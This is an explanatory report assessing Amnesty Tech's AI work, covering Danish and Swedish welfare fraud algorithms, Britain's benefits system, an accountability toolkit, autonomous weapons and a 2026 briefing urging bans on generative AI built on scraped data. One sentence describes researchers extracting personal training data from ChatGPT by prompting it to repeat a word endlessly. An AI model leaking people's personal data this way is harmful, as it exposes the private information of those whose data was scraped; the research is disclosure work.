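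One of the four, "Really Single", looks for people who claim benefits as single parents or single pensioners but may have a partner. It repeatedly splits the data by details such as income, how long someone has lived in an area, and the size of their home. A person whose record separates from everyone else's after only a few splits is an outlier and may be investigated. Someone living alone in a large house or a big family in a small flat could stand out.

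Amnesty was concerned that people can be unusual for reasons unrelated to fraud. A Danish study from 2022 found that 3% of older people from the majority population lived in extended families, compared with 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. An algorithm that treats crowded homes as suspicious could therefore flag minorities more often, even without using data on ethnicity.

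According to Udbetaling Danmark's figures for 2023, 54% of the cases it opened using the Really Single algorithm turned out to be legitimate, though the algorithm also found many incorrect payments. Amnesty International demanded that the authority prevent false positives entirely, which no method of choosing cases could do. It would be more useful to know whether honest claimants from some groups are more likely to be investigated than others, which the 54% figure doesn't show.

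A second algorithm, "Model Abroad", helps find people who may have left Denmark while still collecting benefits. It estimates how strong their ties to other countries are, using details such as citizenship, travel, property and bank accounts. Investigators then focus on people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. An official told Amnesty that foreign pensioners have a greater incentive to move abroad because they may have family there.

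The other two algorithms deal with sick leave and maternity benefits. The maternity algorithm was trained on only about 25 to 30 past cases, all from 2016.

### What Denmark refused to share

In January 2024 the lab proposed a joint audit to the authority's data scientists, who turned it down. Udbetaling Danmark also refused to release its code and data, arguing that the data was sensitive and that fraudsters could exploit details of the models. It removed many of the inputs from the documents it did provide, along with the weights that determine how much each input counts.

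The lab then asked for figures on the risk ratings of different demographic groups. Udbetaling Danmark replied that it did not hold the demographic data and continually overwrote its records of high-risk cases. Amnesty accepted that this protected people's privacy, but said the authority should at least keep group totals so that someone could check for bias.

In 2017 Bacciarelli worried about systems too complicated for their own developers to explain. In Denmark, the main obstacle to understanding the algorithms was secrecy. At least one of them uses a simple, well-known statistical method, and outsiders could have learned a lot about it from the full documents.

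Amnesty concluded that the system subjected benefit recipients to mass surveillance and risked discriminating against migrants, people with disabilities, older people and people on low incomes. It also said using citizenship in Model Abroad was direct discrimination. The evidence on citizenship is strongest, because the authority's documents list it as an input. The wider claim about who is investigated is plausible but has not been measured.

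The interviews show how stressful the scrutiny can be. In GIJN's *How We Did It*, the lab quotes one person who compared it to "sitting at the end of the gun". A man in one focus group said his council had suggested he register as separated because his wife of 46 years had moved into a nursing home. It is unclear whether an algorithm had any part in his case.

Udbetaling Danmark denied that the models were discriminatory by design. It said that a caseworker reviewed every case before any decision, and that citizenship had little weight in Model Abroad. A person also needed weak ties to Denmark to be flagged. Amnesty replied that using citizenship was discriminatory, whatever its weight.

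The two sides also disagreed about the European Union's AI Act, which bans some forms of "social scoring", meaning systems that rate people on their behaviour or characteristics and lead to unfair treatment. Amnesty argued that the ban probably covered the Danish system and that the authority should pause it. Udbetaling Danmark said its checks were lawful and proportionate and had a clear purpose. The European Commission had not yet published its guidance on the ban, so Amnesty's reading was untested.

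### Sweden had the missing numbers

Two weeks after the Danish report, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation of an algorithm at Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, with the sort of statistical evidence that the Danish report had lacked. The agency had rejected their first request for information in October 2021 and nearly all of the dozens that followed. After three years and two court cases, the journalists obtained an unpublished dataset on thousands of people who had applied for a benefit for parents of sick children.

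With this data the journalists could compare the people the algorithm selected with the results of random checks. Women made no more mistakes in their applications than men, but the algorithm was over 1.5 times as likely to select them for investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. People with a foreign background, people on below-median incomes and people without a degree were also overrepresented. The journalists published their data and analysis so others could check them.

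Amnesty campaigned on the findings but did not do this analysis itself. *Authorities Must Discontinue Discriminatory AI Systems Used by Welfare Agency* (2024) credited the journalists and called for an immediate end to the system. The measured difference between men and women made the Swedish case much harder to dismiss than a warning about risk. Sweden's data protection authority took up the case in June 2025, and the welfare agency suspended the algorithm, according to Computer Weekly.

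### Britain's benefits system

In July 2025 Amnesty published a report on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs benefits such as Universal Credit. According to Amnesty International USA's *Government's Unchecked Use of Tech and AI Systems* (2025), the report found that the department kept testing, introducing and withdrawing expensive digital systems, and that this made benefits harder to claim for people with disabilities, serious health conditions or little money.

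The British report covers digital technology in general as well as AI. For example, someone who cannot use an online form may lose money even if no algorithm assesses the claim. Computer Weekly noted that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had published its own report that month, and that both groups warned of bias and secrecy in the department's use of AI.

Later in July a member of parliament asked whether the department told claimants when it used algorithms to assess them. The minister Andrew Western cited a published charter on personal data and said that the department did not use AI "to replace human judgement" in deciding or refusing payments (Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025)). Denmark had given much the same defence. This defence leaves open how the department chooses which claims its staff examine, which was Amnesty's main concern in Denmark.

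### A toolkit for other investigators

In December 2025 the lab published the *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit*, a guide for journalists, campaigners and community groups based on its own experience. The eight chapters cover a project from choosing a subject to going to court.

Investigators start by finding out which agency uses a system, whom it might harm and what information is already public. They also check whether a local group is already doing the work and, where possible, let it take the lead. Later chapters explain how to request documents, interview people who may fear reprisals, test an algorithm and campaign for changes. The lab warns that an investigation can take years and still fail.

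Like the Toronto Declaration, the toolkit relies on existing human rights law because governments have already accepted its obligations. It treats technical tests as only one part of an investigation, since a system can cause harm even when its software works as intended. The lab is wary of research that looks only at code, which can give the impression that a technical fix would be enough.

Satija's comments at the launch were much less hopeful than Amnesty's in 2017. She said governments were backing enormous investments in AI and giving companies "a free hand" whatever the effect on human rights, and that she wanted the toolkit to "democratize knowledge" about these systems (Amnesty International, 2025). The toolkit can help more people ask for evidence, but it can't make agencies release their data or keep the records needed to test for bias.

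## What does Amnesty Tech want done about AI, and does its case hold?

Amnesty's demands on AI now range from general regulation to outright bans. *AI Action Summit Must Meaningfully Center Binding and Enforceable Regulation* (2025) set out the general demands before the summit, a meeting of governments and technology companies in Paris in February 2025. In the full text, which Amnesty International (2025) published as the summit opened, Satija wanted the rules to cover police, border and security agencies as well as companies, and research and testing as well as finished products. She said people should be able to find out when AI has supported a decision about them, get an explanation and seek redress. She also complained that the organisers had done too little to help human rights advocates who needed visas.

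About 60 countries signed a closing declaration calling for international regulation, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). The United States and Britain did not sign, and the declaration was not binding.

Amnesty International also campaigns for a ban on facial recognition systems, which it says violate privacy and threaten freedom of assembly and expression. It is mainly concerned with systems that search for a face in a large database, as police might do with footage of a protest. The databases often contain images of people who never agreed to be in them. Amnesty regards these searches as indiscriminate mass surveillance, which it thinks can never be a proportionate interference with privacy.

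Amnesty renewed its oldest demand on AI, a treaty on autonomous weapons, in November 2026. In *Menschenrechtsorganisationen fordern weltweites Abkommen zum Umgang mit autonomen Waffen* (2026), Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots urged governments to start negotiations at the following week's review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Julia Duchrow, secretary general of Amnesty Germany, said that such weapons were already being developed and tested, and that some were in use.

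Midway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. The meeting ended on 21 November with a promise of more talks to develop new rules within two years, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

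### The argument of "Unlawful by Design"

In May 2026 Amnesty went much further and called on states to prohibit standalone generative AI systems built on unlawful web scraping, the automated extraction of data from websites. The briefing is titled *Unlawful by design* on Amnesty's website and *Violations in the Shell* (2026) on the PDF's cover.

The argument starts with how companies collect training data. Up to 60% of the training data for systems like ChatGPT reportedly came from Common Crawl, an archive of scraped web pages. The image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney relied on LAION-5B, a database of captions and links for billions of images. Collections this large include people's names, photographs, social media posts and sometimes medical images, usually without their knowledge or consent.

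AI models can reproduce some of this material. In December 2023 researchers showed that ChatGPT would output personal data from its training if a user told it to repeat the word "poem" endlessly. Meta and Google let users opt out of having their data used for training, but Amnesty points out that opting out does not remove data that companies have already scraped.

Amnesty then turns to Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. Interference is allowed only if it is provided for by a clear law, has a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. The UN human rights office has said that sharing information publicly does not remove its protection. Amnesty concludes that mass scraping, like facial recognition databases, fails the test because it takes in everyone's data indiscriminately.

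Amnesty also argues that companies could have built their products differently, for example by training smaller models on specialised data. Likhita Banerji, who heads the Algorithmic Accountability Lab, said in Amnesty International's *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* that "these choices are not inevitable". Amnesty reasons that because the breach is part of the design, asking users to behave responsibly cannot fix it, and states should prohibit the products.

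In the briefing's summary, Amnesty calls these systems "fundamentally incompatible" with human rights law. In the conclusion it writes, more cautiously, that many of their design features "appear incompatible with aspects of" that law. This narrower claim would support investigating each system, but it is a weak basis for a general ban.

### Discrimination, thought and the environment

Amnesty also objects to bias in what the finished systems produce. When researchers asked DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, for pictures of Australian pharmacists, about 70% of the people in them were men and none had dark skin. Women make up 64% of the country's pharmacists. A 2023 study led by Abeba Birhane found that hateful content and racist stereotyping increased as datasets grew. This finding matters to Amnesty's case because it connects discrimination to the scale of the scraping.

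The connection is weaker for sexual images of real people. In 2024, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children recorded a 1,325% rise in reports involving AI-generated child abuse material. A ban on scraping personal data would not necessarily prevent such images, since a user can upload a classmate's photo to an app.

Amnesty is also worried about freedom of thought, which international law treats as absolute. People may trust a chatbot's answers too readily, or change their views when software suggests how to finish a sentence. Amnesty argues that such suggestions "may constitute coercion". This is its weakest legal claim, because Amnesty accepts that the suggestions may not be malicious, and the UN report it relies on gives considerable weight to whether a malicious actor is exploiting unequal power.

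On the environment, Amnesty cites a 48% rise in Google's greenhouse gas emissions since 2019 and a 29% rise in Microsoft's between 2020 and 2024. It attributes both increases to data centres, and Google's partly to its suppliers. These figures don't isolate generative AI, and both periods begin before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The local evidence is more specific. Residents of Cerrillos in Chile and Querétaro in Mexico, both prone to drought, have fought plans for new data centres. Amnesty wants governments to require environmental assessments of such projects, but does not give environmental damage as a reason for the ban.

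### What the ban would cover

Amnesty defines a standalone system as a product sold specifically for its generative abilities, such as a chatbot or an image generator. The definition excludes generative features in larger products, such as a writing assistant in a word processor. The briefing also leaves out facial recognition, predictive policing and automated welfare decisions, which Amnesty has covered elsewhere.

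It is harder to tell what makes scraping "unlawful". In its recommendations to states, Amnesty defines it as mass collection of training data from the web "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data". A company could still scrape under this definition if it effectively kept personal data out. The press release drops this condition and defines unlawful scraping as bulk collection through the web, which would cover almost every large model. JURIST's *Amnesty International raises concerns about use of unlawful data collection systems* reported the demand as a ban on the data collection systems, which would be a third policy.

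Amnesty is also unclear about what should happen when AI systems discriminate. In its conclusion, it calls for a ban on systems that have "demonstrated patterns of discrimination", whatever data they were trained on. In its recommendations, it asks states only to stop using AI where it worsens inequality or creates new discrimination. Researchers have found bias in many of the leading models, so the ban could cover most of the market even if companies stopped scraping personal data.

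The exemption for larger products is difficult to defend. A chatbot and a writing assistant can run on the same model, and if the company violated people's privacy to train it, the violation is the same in both. Amnesty gives no reason for treating them differently. It may have wanted a target that regulators could easily identify, but a company could try to avoid the ban by selling its chatbot as part of an office suite. Amnesty partly addresses this problem by telling companies to stop scraping personal data without consent for any AI training, but that would apply to future training, and companies could keep using existing models in larger products.

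### What the companies told Amnesty

The briefing is a legal analysis of other people's research. Amnesty assessed popular products against human rights standards using academic studies, campaign groups' reports, press investigations and the companies' own documents. The briefing reports no tests of the models by Amnesty and no interviews with people they had harmed, unlike Amnesty's Danish welfare investigation.

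Amnesty wrote to ten companies, and five had replied by publication. It asked six of the ten about scraping, and only OpenAI and Meta answered. Google, DeepSeek, Midjourney and Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, did not. Anthropic was not on the list, although Amnesty discusses the US military's use of its Claude model.

Meta said it was committed to the UN's principles on business and human rights but did not have time to respond to each point, and sent links to its reports and policies. OpenAI gave a more specific reply, saying it limited the personal information used in training, for example by excluding sources that aggregate large amounts of personal data, and trained its models to refuse requests for private information about individuals.

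Amnesty responded that it had not verified OpenAI's claims and that they did not directly affect its findings. But the claims do matter to the findings, because Amnesty's own definition of unlawful scraping depends on whether a company protects against collecting personal data. Amnesty could have argued that OpenAI's measures were too weak, because excluding sites that compile personal details still leaves in people who appear in news stories, blogs and forums. Amnesty does not make that argument, so it never establishes how much filtering would be enough.

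The other three replies were about different issues. Microsoft said an independent firm had assessed the human rights impact of its generative AI between September 2024 and April 2025. Amazon described an air-cooled design for its data centres in Querétaro that would not need a continuous supply of cooling water. Amnesty noted that Amazon had said little about energy use and had not published the action plans from its own risk assessment. Amnesty had written to Intel about discrimination. Intel replied that it might not control every use of its products but held its customers to its standards.

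### Does a breach in training justify a ban?

If Amnesty is right that the companies violated people's privacy, a ban would have some advantages over a fine, which a rich company can pay while continuing to profit from the model. It is also difficult to remove one person's information from a trained model, so deleting the original data may not undo the harm.

But regulators have options between a fine and a ban. They could order a company to filter its data and retrain the model, or to block the model from revealing personal details. A ban would also affect the people who use these systems to find information. Amnesty says in the same briefing that states may restrict the right to seek and receive information only when the restriction is necessary and proportionate. It applies that kind of test to scraping but not to the ban it proposes.

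Amnesty has some support from UN experts. In 2020 E. Tendayi Achiume, then the special rapporteur on racism, suggested that states might need to ban some digital technologies until they could reduce the risk of discrimination. Her successor, Ashwini K.P., asked states in 2024 to consider banning AI systems with unacceptable human rights risks. In these recommendations, neither expert concluded that all chatbots trained on scraped data are unlawful.

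The comparison with facial recognition is also imperfect. Police use a face database to identify a particular person, whom they may then question or arrest. A company training a language model uses a person's post as one of billions of examples, usually without interest in who wrote it. Amnesty answers that models can leak personal data and that governments can use them to expand surveillance. Its most alarming example is a language model that Israeli forces reportedly developed from Palestinians' conversations. However, they obtained those conversations through surveillance, so a ban on web scraping would not have stopped them.

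### Consent and European law

Amnesty relies heavily on the lack of consent, but European data protection law lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not override. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said this could in principle be a lawful basis for training AI. The company must show that it needs the data and weigh its interest against the effects on the people concerned, taking into account whether they could reasonably have expected this use.

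The Higher Regional Court in Cologne applied this reasoning in May 2025, when it refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. It refused partly because Meta had told users about its plans and given them a way to object. The decision was a preliminary one in urgent proceedings, and it concerned posts on Meta's own platforms. Someone whose personal blog ends up in Common Crawl may never find out, so their case against a company that trained on it would be stronger.

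Amnesty does not discuss either decision. The European examples it gives all go against AI companies. The Italian regulator accused OpenAI of breaking data protection law, and the Polish one opened an investigation. Other examples have little to do with privacy. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a copyright case over song lyrics, and a Dutch regulator's study found that chatbots gave distorted voting advice.

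Human rights law can demand more than European law does, so Amnesty could argue that the regulators are too lenient. It would still have to explain why a careful company could never meet the regulators' conditions. The board's opinion also gives Amnesty some support. Regulators can order a company that trained a model unlawfully to delete the data or, in some circumstances, the model itself. Such an order would have much the same effect as banning the product, but it would come only after an investigation of the particular case.

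### Old evidence and small models

Much of the detailed evidence is about older systems. The Common Crawl figures are for GPT-3, the model Amnesty connects with the first public version of ChatGPT. Amnesty admits it has no data on what went into GPT-5, but considers it "highly likely" that newer models use similar collections and more. This inference is reasonable, because when Amnesty checked the privacy policies of OpenAI, Google and Meta in February 2026, all three still allowed the companies to train on public web data.

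Older evidence is less reliable on how models behave because companies change them often. The pharmacist study and a UNESCO study of gender bias both date from 2024. Amnesty also cites an October 2025 investigation that found caste bias in GPT-5, so the problem had not disappeared, but one investigation cannot show how common such bias is across current products. Companies are partly to blame for the gaps in the evidence because they keep their training data secret. Amnesty considers that secrecy part of what makes the scraping unlawful.

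Amnesty's main example of a better alternative is small language models, which it describes as cheaper to run, more accurate and often trained on local or industry-specific data. They can work well for a narrow task such as sorting customer complaints, but that does not make them a substitute for a chatbot that people use for translation, programming and medical questions. Many small models also learn from scraped web pages or from text that larger models have generated. Models whose developers can show that they had permission to use the data would better address Amnesty's privacy concerns, whatever the models' size.

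### The risks Amnesty leaves out

The briefing does not cover AI that escapes human control, or the use of AI for cyberattacks or developing biological weapons. It mentions military AI as background, including the targeting systems Israel has used in Gaza, but the proposed ban would apply to such systems only if they were standalone generative products.

In February 2025 the president of Amnesty France and the director of Amnesty Italy signed an open letter in Le Monde that called potential future existential risks "a distraction" from the harm AI was already doing to vulnerable people. The European Civic Forum republished the letter as *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025). It commits those two national sections but does not set policy for the whole movement.

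It also fits poorly with Amnesty's campaign against autonomous weapons, which began when they were still largely a future risk. By November 2026, one of its programme directors was calling the weapons "no longer a hypothetical future threat", as Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026) reported. Governments had still agreed only to keep talking.
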